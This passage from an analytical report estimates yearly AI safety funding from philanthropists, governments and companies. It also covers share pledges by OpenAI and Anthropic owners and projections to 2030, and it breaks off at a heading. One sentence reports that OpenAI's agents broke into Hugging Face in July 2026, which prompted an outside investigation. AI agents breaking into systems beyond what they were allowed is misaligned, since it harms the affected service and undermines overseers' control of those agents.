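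*Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025) gives the $133.4 million figure, which is for safety organisations outside the AI companies. The summary is a digest of *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), an annual review of the industry by the investment firm Air Street Capital. CEA's total for 2016 and McAleese's for 2024 also combine money from several kinds of funder.

| Source | Year | Total | Who pays | Method |
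|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 2016 | $6.6 million | All payers, including companies | Recipients' budgets |
| McAleese | 2024 | $111.2 million | Philanthropists, NSF, and companies' grants to outsiders | Grant databases and some guesses |
| *Expected Value of AI Safety Research* | 2024 | $500–700 million | Companies, philanthropists, governments, universities | One round figure per payer |
| Air Street Capital | 2025 | $133.4 million | Anyone who funds independent safety organisations | Recipients' budgets |
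| *Safety Spending at Scale* | 2025 | $700 million–1.25 billion | Companies, philanthropists, governments, universities | A range for each payer |

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a headcount of around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, rather than a dollar total. The charity's 2020 figures in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* imply a cost of $167,000 per person, which would make the total $167 million. At $600,000 per person, which is closer to what AI companies pay, the total would be $600 million.

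The Longterm Wiki's range for 2025 is the sum of four smaller ranges. The single footnote for all four mentions only the size of safety teams, public reporting by three companies, and philanthropic grant databases.

| Payer | Wiki's range for 2025 | Source in the footnote | Other evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $400–700 million | Team sizes and company reporting | About $250 million for Anthropic's compute alone |
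| Philanthropists | $150–250 million | Grant databases | $508 million in commitments |
| Governments | $100–200 million | None | About $121 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million | None | None |

The philanthropic range is clearly too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. It also conflicts with the wiki's own page *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, which puts philanthropic giving at $200 million in 2024 and its growth at 30 percent a year, which would make it $260 million in 2025. That page also lists "FTX regrants" as a main source of philanthropic money in 2024, more than a year after FTX went bankrupt.

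The row for universities probably counts some money twice. The wiki describes some of the philanthropists' money as going to academic research, but also lists academic research as a separate source of funding.

The lab figure seems to depend on a headcount. *Safety Spending at Scale* assumes that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety and earn a combined $550 million to $1.3 billion. At the top of that range, pay alone exceeds the wiki's total for all spending. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found only about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical research. At the wiki's average pay, they would cost between $300 million and $410 million.

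Other Longterm Wiki pages give different totals. *AI Safety Research Value Model* gives current spending as both about $500 million and about $100 million a year. *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* uses $500 million for philanthropy alone, which is close to the best figure for 2025 but at least twice the philanthropic range in the table. A citation of "the Longterm Wiki" could therefore support almost any number from $100 million to $1.25 billion.

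### Investment in AI companies

Some totals count money that investors put into AI companies. *Anthropic just raised $580M. Let's talk about the AI safety funding numbers*, a blog post by dataku, adds up what AI safety organisations raised in 2022. The introduction gives a total of $1.9 billion, but the figures in the table add up to $1.63 billion. The table includes $580 million from Anthropic's funding round, a rough estimate of $1 billion in new money for OpenAI, and $52.6 million raised by all the other organisations combined.

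Investors in those two companies were mainly paying for better models and the products built on them, though some of the money went to safety research. Anthropic reported that safety accounted for 6 percent of its research compute in July 2026. If it had spent the same share of its $580 million round on safety, that would be about $35 million. The share in 2022 could easily have been different, but counting the entire round as safety funding assumes it was 100 percent.

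The mistake also distorts the trend. By dataku's count, AI safety funding grew 4.7-fold between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely because of the two companies. Its 2019 total is about $150 million, even though the same row lists Microsoft's $1 billion pledge to OpenAI as that year's largest single amount.

Market research on AI safety start-ups has a similar problem. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts $439 million of investment in the first five months of 2026, up from $96 million in the same months of 2025. Three companies, LMArena, Goodfire and WitnessAI, raised $358 million of it. LMArena raised $150 million, but it is best known for ranking models by which answers people prefer, which has little to do with preventing harm. Adding these investments to grants would raise the 2026 total by hundreds of millions of dollars that the investors expect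 to get back.

### Pledges that cover several years

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* combines yearly amounts and multi-year commitments in its total of $1,852 million for 2026. It counts about $10 million for Jan Beckers's fund, roughly one year's share of a pledge that runs for three to seven years. But it counts the full $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit, including grants that run into 2028 and 2029.

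Suppose the *Bulletin* counted Coefficient Giving's grants as they are paid, as it does for Beckers. If the grants were paid in two equal yearly parts, Coefficient Giving would pay about $676 million in 2026, and the *Bulletin*'s total would fall from $1,852 million to $1,528 million. With three parts, it would pay $506 million and the total would be $1,358 million. The *Bulletin* is a guide for people looking for grants, who mostly want to know how much funders are willing to promise, so counting the full commitments is reasonable for them. But adding $1,852 million to a government's yearly budget or a company's yearly costs mixes multi-year commitments with yearly amounts.

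### Comparing safety with all AI spending

The best-known comparison of this kind is Air Street Capital's claim that independent safety organisations have smaller annual budgets than "what leading labs collectively spend in a single day". If those budgets total $133.4 million, the labs would have to spend more than $48.7 billion a year for the claim to be true, and that must include a great deal besides research. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or about $11 million a day, so $133.4 million would have covered about 12 days of it. The comparison also doesn't count the labs' own safety teams as safety spending.

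*Safety Research & Resources*, another page of the same wiki, contains a more extreme version. It compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building AGI with about $10 million of "public sector" safety research, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 that it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But the page also puts AI safety funding at 0.0004 percent of world GDP, or about $440 million if world GDP is roughly $110 trillion. With that figure, the ratio is about 230 to 1.

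The AI spending chosen for comparison matters just as much. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts planned capital spending by four large American cloud companies at about $733 billion for the year. That is more than 700 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit, but much of it will pay for data centres that serve customers. The fairest available comparison is within a single company. In July 2026 Anthropic used nearly 16 times as much compute for other research as for safety research. Safety was still a small part of the work, but a much larger part than a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would suggest.

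### A combined total for 2025

The next table combines yearly funding from philanthropy, governments and companies, in millions of dollars. "Reported" means funders or people who track them published the amounts. "Inferred" means the amounts were calculated from published figures, for example by spreading a grant over its term. "Assumed" means at least one important number in the calculation has no evidence behind it.

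| Payer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | 338 (inferred) | 410 (inferred) | 501 (reported) |
| Governments | 106 (inferred) | 121 (inferred) | 132 (assumed) |
| Companies, safety staff | 32 (inferred) | 180 (assumed) | 360 (assumed) |
| Companies, safety compute | 123 (assumed) | 492 (assumed) | 1,230 (assumed) |
| Total | 599 | 1,203 | 2,223 |

The philanthropic totals differ between columns only in whether Coefficient Giving's grants are counted as paid in three yearly installments, in two, or all at once. Other funders add $157 million in each column. To avoid double counting, the table then subtracts the $7 million that LTFF and Manifund gave in 2025. This subtracts slightly too much, because some of their money came from donors outside the list.

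The low estimate of government spending covers Britain and the United States. The middle estimate adds Canada, Australia and the EU. The high estimate includes all the initial funding for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, on the assumption that it was spent in 2025.

For company staff, the low figure is McAleese's estimate from 2023. The middle figure assumes that half of the 600 technical researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* work at AI companies and cost $600,000 each. The high figure assumes that all 600 work there. That is too many, because independent groups such as Redwood Research employ some of them, so the figure is an upper limit if the headcount is roughly correct.

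Compute is harder to estimate because only Anthropic has published a share for safety. In the low estimate, Anthropic is assumed to have used 3 percent of its research compute for safety in 2025, and other companies are assumed to have spent nothing. In the middle estimate, Anthropic's assumed share is 6 percent, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each assumed to have spent half as many dollars as Anthropic. In the high estimate, Anthropic's assumed share is 10 percent, and the other two companies are each assumed to have spent the same dollar amount as Anthropic.

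The table leaves out universities, investment in start-ups and companies' grants to outside researchers. Known grants of this last type, from the AI Safety Fund and from OpenAI to the Alignment Project, would add only about $12 million. The table also leaves out money that recipients report, because funders have usually reported it already. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF as contributors, and all three are already in the philanthropic row. It also names CSET, which has itself received more than $100 million from Coefficient Giving.

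The best estimate of the total for 2025 is about $1.2 billion, but it could be wrong by a factor of two. This estimate falls within the Longterm Wiki's range, but partly by coincidence, because the wiki's figure for philanthropists is much too low and the wiki has an extra row for universities.

Company compute causes most of the uncertainty, accounting for $1,107 million (68 percent) of the $1,624 million difference between the low and high totals. Company staff account for another 20 percent, philanthropists for 10 percent and governments for less than 2 percent. Without the two company rows, the total is $531 million, with a range of $444 million to $633 million, which is a fairly good estimate by the standards of this subject.

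Philanthropic funding may be higher than even the high column allows. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450 million to $750 million in 2024, but the published figures for individual funders add up to only about $250 million.

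Some of the difference could be real. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give large amounts to AI safety, and many of their grants may never appear on a public list. Its "safety and security" category may also be broader. Alternatively, the ratio could be rough. *Safety Research & Resources* puts it at 20 to 40, and at 40 the implied total would be $225 million to $375 million, which fits the published figures.

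If the ratio of 20 is right, a figure for 2025 would be about $780 million, which is the middle of the range ($600 million) plus the $183 million increase in Coefficient Giving's own commitments. The high total would then rise to about $2.5 billion, and company compute would still be the largest source of uncertainty.

### Who pays the most

Excluding company compute, philanthropists provide the most money in every column. In the middle column, they provide $410 million, companies $180 million and governments $121 million.

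When compute is included, companies become the largest source of money in the middle column, at $672 million. They also lead in the high column, by more than three to one. In the low column, philanthropists remain ahead, with $338 million to the companies' $155 million.

Whether companies or philanthropists spent more in 2025 therefore depends on the cost of companies' safety compute, which nobody has measured. Using the middle estimates for staff and philanthropy, companies spent more if that compute cost over $230 million. Anthropic's alone is estimated at $246 million, but that assumes safety's share of research compute was the same as in one week of a different year. If the share was 5 percent instead of 6, and other companies spent nothing on safety compute, philanthropists spent more. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind very likely used some compute for safety, so companies probably spent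 the most.

This doesn't mean that companies have replaced philanthropists. A grant to an independent group can pay for research that a company would rather not fund, such as an outside test of its own models, while a company's safety budget mostly goes to problems with the systems it is building. An independent researcher can draw a salary from the $672 million only if a company hires them or gives them a grant.

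### A combined total for 2026

The evidence for 2026 is weaker because the year is not over and some of the philanthropic figures are forecasts. The table is again in millions of dollars.

| Payer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | 906 (inferred) | 1,076 (inferred) | 1,804 (reported, mostly forecasts) |
| Governments | 105 (inferred) | 121 (inferred) | 128 (inferred) |
| Companies, safety staff | 32 (assumed) | 180 (assumed) | 360 (assumed) |
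| Companies, safety compute | 360 (assumed) | 1,440 (assumed) | 3,600 (assumed) |
| Total | 1,403 | 2,817 | 5,892 |

Philanthropists' figures again depend on whether Coefficient Giving pays its grants in three parts, in two or at once. Other funders contribute $448 million in the low and middle columns, the cautious count of the amounts they have reached or announced. The high column uses their November forecasts, which total $852 million. Each column subtracts the $48 million of known overlap between funders.

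The high figure for governments reflects only a stronger pound. No column includes Britain's additional £120 million. Nobody has published a new count of company safety staff, so the company row repeats the 2025 figures.

The compute row starts from the lowest estimate for Anthropic's third quarter, $720 million at a yearly rate, which assumes that 30 percent of its compute spending went to research. Anthropic almost certainly spent less earlier in the year. Benaich reports that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about $30 billion in January to $105 billion by late summer, and much of the new business needed more chips. The low column therefore halves the $720 million and leaves out other companies. The middle column uses the full $720 million and adds an assumed $360 million each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The high column raises the research share to 50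 percent, which gives $1.2 billion for Anthropic, and adds an assumed $1.2 billion each for the other two companies.

Philanthropists and governments together provide about $1.2 billion in the middle column, more than twice as much as in 2025. That growth is well supported because most of it comes from Coefficient Giving's larger commitments. The rise in company compute, from $492 million to $1,440 million, is much less certain. It comes from Anthropic's larger bill for chips, and the estimate keeps the safety share at 6 percent in both years.

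Company compute now accounts for 72 percent of the gap between the low and high totals. The method widens this gap because it calculates the figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as multiples of Anthropic's. Each extra dollar in Anthropic's figure adds two dollars to the middle total and three to the high one. A single audited figure from either OpenAI or Google DeepMind would narrow the range more than a complete list of philanthropic grants.

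## Wealth pledged from AI companies

People and organisations that own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside or promised several hundred billion dollars' worth of them for charity. Less than 0.5 percent of that would exceed what philanthropists are likely to commit to AI safety in 2026. Most of the wealth is still in shares, and it doesn't belong in an annual total until someone grants it.

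### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), which an AI system wrote from public information, puts the stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $850 billion, the stake was worth about $220 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still used the outdated $130 billion figure in October 2026.

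During the restructuring, the foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives no deadline beyond "the years ahead" and no split between the two. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) describes the whole $25 billion as a bet on AI resilience, although some of it is for curing diseases. If the foundation spent half of the money on resilience, that would be $1.25 billion a year over ten years, or $0.5 billion a year over 25 years. Either amount would also have to cover work other than model safety, such as biosecurity.

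In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It plans to give that amount within about a year, across all its programmes. The $1 billion includes early spending from its $25 billion pledge, according to the foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, so adding the two pledges together would count some money twice.

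A grant budget of $1 billion is less than 0.5 percent of a $220 billion stake. A private foundation of that size would have to distribute roughly $11 billion a year, but according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*, no minimum applies to the OpenAI Foundation. Its giving has still grown, from $7.6 million in 2024, according to the grants website Granted AI, to about $41 million in 2025. It had approved more than $750 million by late September 2026.

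### Anthropic's founders, fund and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together own about 1.69 billion shares in the company, have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the price from the last private funding round to value their combined holdings at $99.3 billion in October 2026, which made the pledges worth $79.4 billion. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. The 41 percent increase in less than a month came entirely from the higher share price.

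Sataua reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify their timing or recipients. The founders could keep their pledges without giving up control of Anthropic. A company they own together has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a founder can stay in it after giving away 98 percent of their ordinary shares. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That concern could lead him to fund AI safety, but it is a more direct reason to fund work on jobs and poverty.

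In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced a separate plan, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If stockholders approve, the company will commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. With a baseline of $1 trillion and a company value of $2 trillion, the board could make two additions if each step is half of the baseline, bringing the fund to 9 percent, or $180 billion. If each step is 50 percent above the last one, the board could make only one addition, bringing the fund to 7 percent, or $140 billion.

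Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the company, because that work also has commercial value. The fund could still give to outside safety groups, but supporting them doesn't seem to be its main purpose.

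Employees have their own programme, in which they pledge shares and Anthropic adds more. About half the staff take part. According to Olson, Anthropic added three shares for each one that early hires donated, so a $1 million gift became $4 million. Anthropic makes the match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights but generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

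*Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the founders' pledge, the planned fund, employee giving and company matching will together dedicate roughly 20 percent of the company's shares to the public good. At the November valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth about $300 billion. The founders' pledge accounts for $112 billion and the planned fund for $75 billion, which leaves about $113 billion for employee giving and company matching. That remainder is rough, because each percentage point of error in the 20 percent estimate changes it by $15 billion.

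| Pool | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | October 2025 | $130 billion |
| | End of 2025 | $167 billion |
| | May 2026 | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders, 80% of their shares | October 2026, last private price | $79 billion |
| | November 2026, listing price | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares (planned) | October 2026, last private price | $50 billion |
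| | November 2026, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| Anthropic's employees and the company's match | November 2026, inferred | $113 billion |

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also owned part of Anthropic. Pollard, citing the *New York Times*, reports that they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The size of the stake isn't public. If the nonprofit funds grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, that money is already in Coefficient Giving's totals.

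### Ransohoff's estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of what this wealth could pay for each year comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff works at the payments company Stripe and published the essay in May 2026. She describes the calculation as "napkin math". It covers giving to all causes, and has three pools:

- OpenAI Foundation: 26 percent of $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
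- Anthropic's founders: 80 percent of a 13 percent stake in a $900 billion company, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion. She started from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion made when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. She assumes that donors will want to spend 10 percent of it a year, or $37 billion. By her figures, foundations pay out an average of 5 to 9 percent a year, and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. For the upper end of her range, she supposes that both companies double in value and that donors raise their payout rate to 15 percent. That comes to $111 billion a year, which she rounds to about $100 billion.

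Later information suggests that her figure for Anthropic's founders was too high and that her $60 billion for its employees was probably too low. The October share count implies that the founders owned about 10 percent of the company, so their figure should have been nearer $72 billion. Scaling the older estimate for employees to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and she chose a number near the bottom of that range. Replacing her two Anthropic figures with the November value of Anthropic's pledges, including the new fund, raises total assets to about $520 billion and a 10 percent payout to $52 billion a year.

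The range of $37 billion to $100 billion does not account for bad outcomes. Ransohoff mentions several, including a collapse like that of FTX, delays in listing the companies, and slower spending by donors, but gives no figures for them. The next table shows annual payouts in billions of dollars, applying different payout rates to her $370 billion and to half and double that amount.

| Assets | 5% payout | 10% payout | 15% payout |
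|---|---|---|---|
| $185 billion | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| $370 billion | 19 | 37 | 56 |
| $740 billion | 37 | 74 | 111 |

Most of the figures in the news are versions of the same calculation. Berger, of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes this as essentially Ransohoff's model. Pollard wrongly cites Ransohoff's $37 billion as a minimum. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, uses a 5 percent payout instead and gets about $17 billion. These should count as one estimate with different inputs, since nobody yet has data on how much the new donors spend.

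### From shares to yearly grants

Several things have to happen before a pledge of shares pays for any AI safety work. In simplified form:

Yearly AI safety grants = number of shares given × price at sale × payout rate × share for AI safety

The number of shares is still uncertain because the founders can change their minds and Anthropic's fund needs stockholders' approval before it receives anything. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the November listing will have little effect on grants in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation can sell shares privately or wait for OpenAI's planned listing.

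Share prices can change a great deal before a pledge is paid. Anthropic's founders pledged 80 percent of their shares, so the amount charities receive will rise or fall in proportion to the share price. The OpenAI Foundation promised a fixed $25 billion, so it carries more of the risk itself. That sum was 19 percent of the foundation's stake in October 2025 and 11 percent by May 2026, so it could still keep its promise if OpenAI's shares fell by half.

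The donor also has to choose a legal form for the money. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so the minimum payout for private foundations won't apply to it. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP that under this arrangement "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities. Analysts will have to decide whether to count its grants under companies or philanthropy, and avoid counting them twice.

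After receiving shares, one of these vehicles still has to sell them or use other cash, decide how much to spend each year, and find recipients before it can make grants to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's $372.7 million transfer in 2022 showed that moving assets is not the same as making a grant. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". An organisation with hundreds of billions of dollars and a small grantmaking staff may spend far less than its assets would allow.

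AI safety has to compete with other causes for the pledged money. Many of the likely donors have ties to effective altruism, which also supports global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion in July 2026. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) for spending on things like malaria nets and malnutrition treatment. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need to receive the money. Donors will also have their own interests. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon give to a savings programme for American children.

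A hypothetical example shows how much these steps can matter. A founder has shares worth $10 billion at the listing price and gives 80 percent of them to her charity, which sells them all. The table shows the charity's first full year of grants.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged shares at the listing price | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Fall in price before the sale | 50% | 25% | 0% |
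| Proceeds | $4 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| Payout rate | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Grants to all causes | $200 million | $600 million | $1,600 million |
| Share for AI safety | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Grants to AI safety | $10 million | $120 million | $800 million |

The high result is 80 times the low one. The share price accounts for a factor of two, the payout rate for four, and the choice of cause for ten. The donor's preferences could easily matter more than the share price, which is the focus of news coverage. In the middle case, AI safety gets 1.2 percent of her original fortune each year.

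### What AI safety has received so far

Very little of this money has visibly reached AI safety. In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation gave almost entirely to community groups. That December, it gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American nonprofits.

In June, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, the clearest sum for 2026. Only one of the programme's four areas is "AI model safety", which includes independent testing of models and research on aligning, interpreting and controlling them. The foundation has not published how the money is split between the areas, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million.

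For comparison, the foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, beginning with Alzheimer's disease. It added more than $125 million for public health data in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in October (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Together with the resilience grants, these announcements total about $405 million. If the resilience grants were split equally among their areas, model safety would receive 8 percent of that total.

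That share may grow. In August the foundation was still looking for the first grantmaker for its model safety programme, so it probably hasn't decided most of what the programme will fund. It plans to give safety groups what it calls "AI resources" as well as money. If these include computing power, an analyst should list them separately from grants. The OpenAI Foundation says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September.

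OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant in February 2026 for an international project with other technology companies. Vox points out that this money came from the company, not the foundation. It is almost certainly the same grant as the £5.6 million OpenAI gave to Britain's Alignment Project, since the amounts match, so it should not be counted again under the foundation.

Anthropic's largest announced gifts are for purposes other than AI safety. They include $200 million to study and address AI's economic effects, $200 million with the Gates Foundation, and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. The company has given some money to outside safety research, including through the AI Safety Fund. Its employees may already have given more to AI safety, but there is no public total of their gifts.

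### How soon the money could arrive

There are good reasons to expect a large increase. Total giving would stay at its current level only if Ransohoff's $37 billion figure were far too high, and if about 4 percent of that sum went to AI safety, it would match the cautious estimate of philanthropic commitments for 2026. Many of the donors work on AI and already know the field. If they expect very powerful AI within a few years, they also have a reason to give now instead of building an endowment that lasts for generations. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that AI's combination of danger and promise should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier donors.

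Employees may be the first to give large amounts. Many have already pledged shares, and Ransohoff's starting estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion was for money in donor-advised funds, which donors cannot take back. These funds also tend to pay out faster than foundations. The founders have pledged more than her estimate for employees, but their pledge is not yet binding.

However, Soskis also finds that few technology executives have given away most of their wealth. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes the technology industry's record of giving as mixed, especially with windfalls. Ransohoff thinks the world lacks the organisations to use the money well. American charities already handle about $600 billion a year, so she expects they could absorb another $50 billion, but only if the new donors find enough projects they like.

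This problem is even bigger for AI safety because the field is so small. A group that plans for a surge in funding has to hire before the money arrives, and may have to lay people off if it doesn't. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on any one funder. After FTX's collapse, safety groups should probably not make long-term commitments, such as leases, based on pledges that can be revoked.

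### Paying for outside scrutiny

The new wealth could also make the people who examine AI companies dependent on those companies' success. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood relies on philanthropy, including grants from Coefficient Giving. TNW argues that if such grants come to depend on AI shares, a crash in their price would cut the budget for auditing AI when it was most needed.

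Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year, and donors whose wealth is in AI shares provide $16 million of it. If the shares fall by half and the donors keep the same payout rate, the evaluator loses $8 million, or 40 percent of its budget. The companies might cut their own safety teams at the same time. This is mostly a future risk, because Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Donors could reduce the risk by paying grants in full at the start, or by selling their AI shares early and buying other assets.

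The OpenAI Foundation wants to fund independent tests of AI models, but it has a conflict of interest because it controls OpenAI and holds most of its wealth in the company. A test that exposed a serious fault in an OpenAI model could lower the value of the foundation's assets. Even if the foundation doesn't interfere, a group that hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. Political critics who receive grants may hold back for the same reason. According to Vox, several of the foundation's early grantees belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had opposed the company's restructuring.

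Some critics would prefer to separate the charities completely from the companies. In the 1990s, nonprofit health insurers in California became ordinary companies only after placing their charitable assets in independent foundations, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts. OpenAI's foundation remains closely tied to the company. Anthropic's fund will have even less independence, because the company will own it.

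Berger argues that philanthropy has a role because governments move slowly and, as he said of the labs, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His argument is strongest for money that the labs and their owners don't control. An evaluator could accept AI wealth through a fund with many donors and independent grantmakers, and keep enough other income to survive if that money stopped. If every safety funder refused money from the labs and their staff, as the Astralis Foundation does, the field would turn down most of the new money.

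## Projections of yearly funding to 2030

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety grew by a factor of 2.1 between 2024 and 2025, and will grow by a factor of 2.8 in 2026 if they reach $1 billion. The simplest projection carries these rates forward. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, starting from $1 billion in 2026.

| Yearly growth factor | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
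| 2.1 (as from 2024 to 2025) | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 19 |
| 2.4 (average of the two years) | 2.4 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 35 |
| 2.8 (as from 2025 to 2026) | 2.8 | 8.1 | 23.1 | 66 |

None of these lines is believable as a forecast. Even the lowest would require Coefficient Giving to commit $19 billion to AI safety in one year, nearly three times what it has given to all causes since it began. Most of its money comes from one couple's fortune, which would run out unless it grew at a similar rate. The highest line reaches more than a tenth of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

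The growth factors also depend on when Coefficient Giving's staff approve large grants. They committed $352 million in August 2026. If they had approved the same grants a few months later, in January 2027, the total for 2026 would be about $648 million and the growth factor 1.8. If funding kept growing at that rate, it would reach $7.5 billion in 2030 instead of $66 billion. When Smith asked Alexander Berger how big Coefficient Giving was likely to become, he answered that "we have basically no idea", because its potential donors at Anthropic are separate individuals.

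Annual growth is lower when measured over a longer period. Philanthropic funding rose from $40 million in 2019, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, to $1.4 billion in 2026, by the cautious estimate. That is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year, though the two figures differ in scope. The blog post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* gives a similar recent growth rate, 1.6 times a year, and projects that philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would give $10.5 billion in 2030.

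The same post estimates that funding these nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost only about $7 billion in present value. That seems to conflict with $10.5 billion in a single year, but the author assumes that donors can double their investments every year until they need the money. With spending that starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by a factor of 1.6, the cost is

1.5 / ln(2 / 1.6) = $6.7 billion

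If spending grew by a factor of 1.9, the cost would be $29 billion, so the result is very sensitive to the gap between spending growth and investment returns. Few investors double their money every year, and without any returns, donors would need about $25 billion for 2026 to 2030 alone.

### Chuzeville's model

Another approach starts from the wealth that donors might give away. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, took Ransohoff's $370 billion of new philanthropic assets as a reference point and asked how much could reach AI safety in a strict sense. The model, published in July, is a chain of multiplications:

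Yearly AI safety funding = assets × share that can be sold × payout rate × share for AI safety

In the base case, new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, with $221.5 billion, and Anthropic's founders, with $78.3 billion. A separate calculation estimates how much the field could spend well, given the people available. The main results follow, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Funding available | Amount the field could use |
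|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2027 | 0.41 | not given |
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 |
| 2033 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| 2035 | 6.84 | 6.84, with capacity for 14.86 |

Funding rises almost 17-fold in 2028, when both donors can sell many more of their shares, and then stays flat. Between 2028 and 2032, funding exceeds what the field can use by a total of about $20 billion. Donors would have to hold back the excess, pay it in stages or spend it on expanding the field.

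The assumptions are generous. Under them, the founders provide $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7 percent of their pool, and the foundation provides $3.17 billion, or 1.4 percent of its pool. To reach these amounts if they could sell everything and gave away 10 percent a year, the founders would have to direct 47 percent of their giving to AI safety and the foundation 14 percent.

Those shares look high. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* offers a guess that 17 percent of the founders' stake will go to good AI safety work, which is 21 percent of what they have pledged. If the OpenAI Foundation split its resilience grants equally, model safety would get about 8 percent of the grants the foundation announced in 2026. With those two shares and a 10 percent payout, the model's result falls by half, to $3.4 billion a year.

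The flat line after 2028 rests on another strong assumption, that investment returns replace whatever the donors give away. Without returns, a pool that pays out 10 percent a year shrinks by about half in seven years. Chuzeville describes the model as a set of scenarios, not a forecast, and invites readers to challenge its inputs.

### Comparing the model with events

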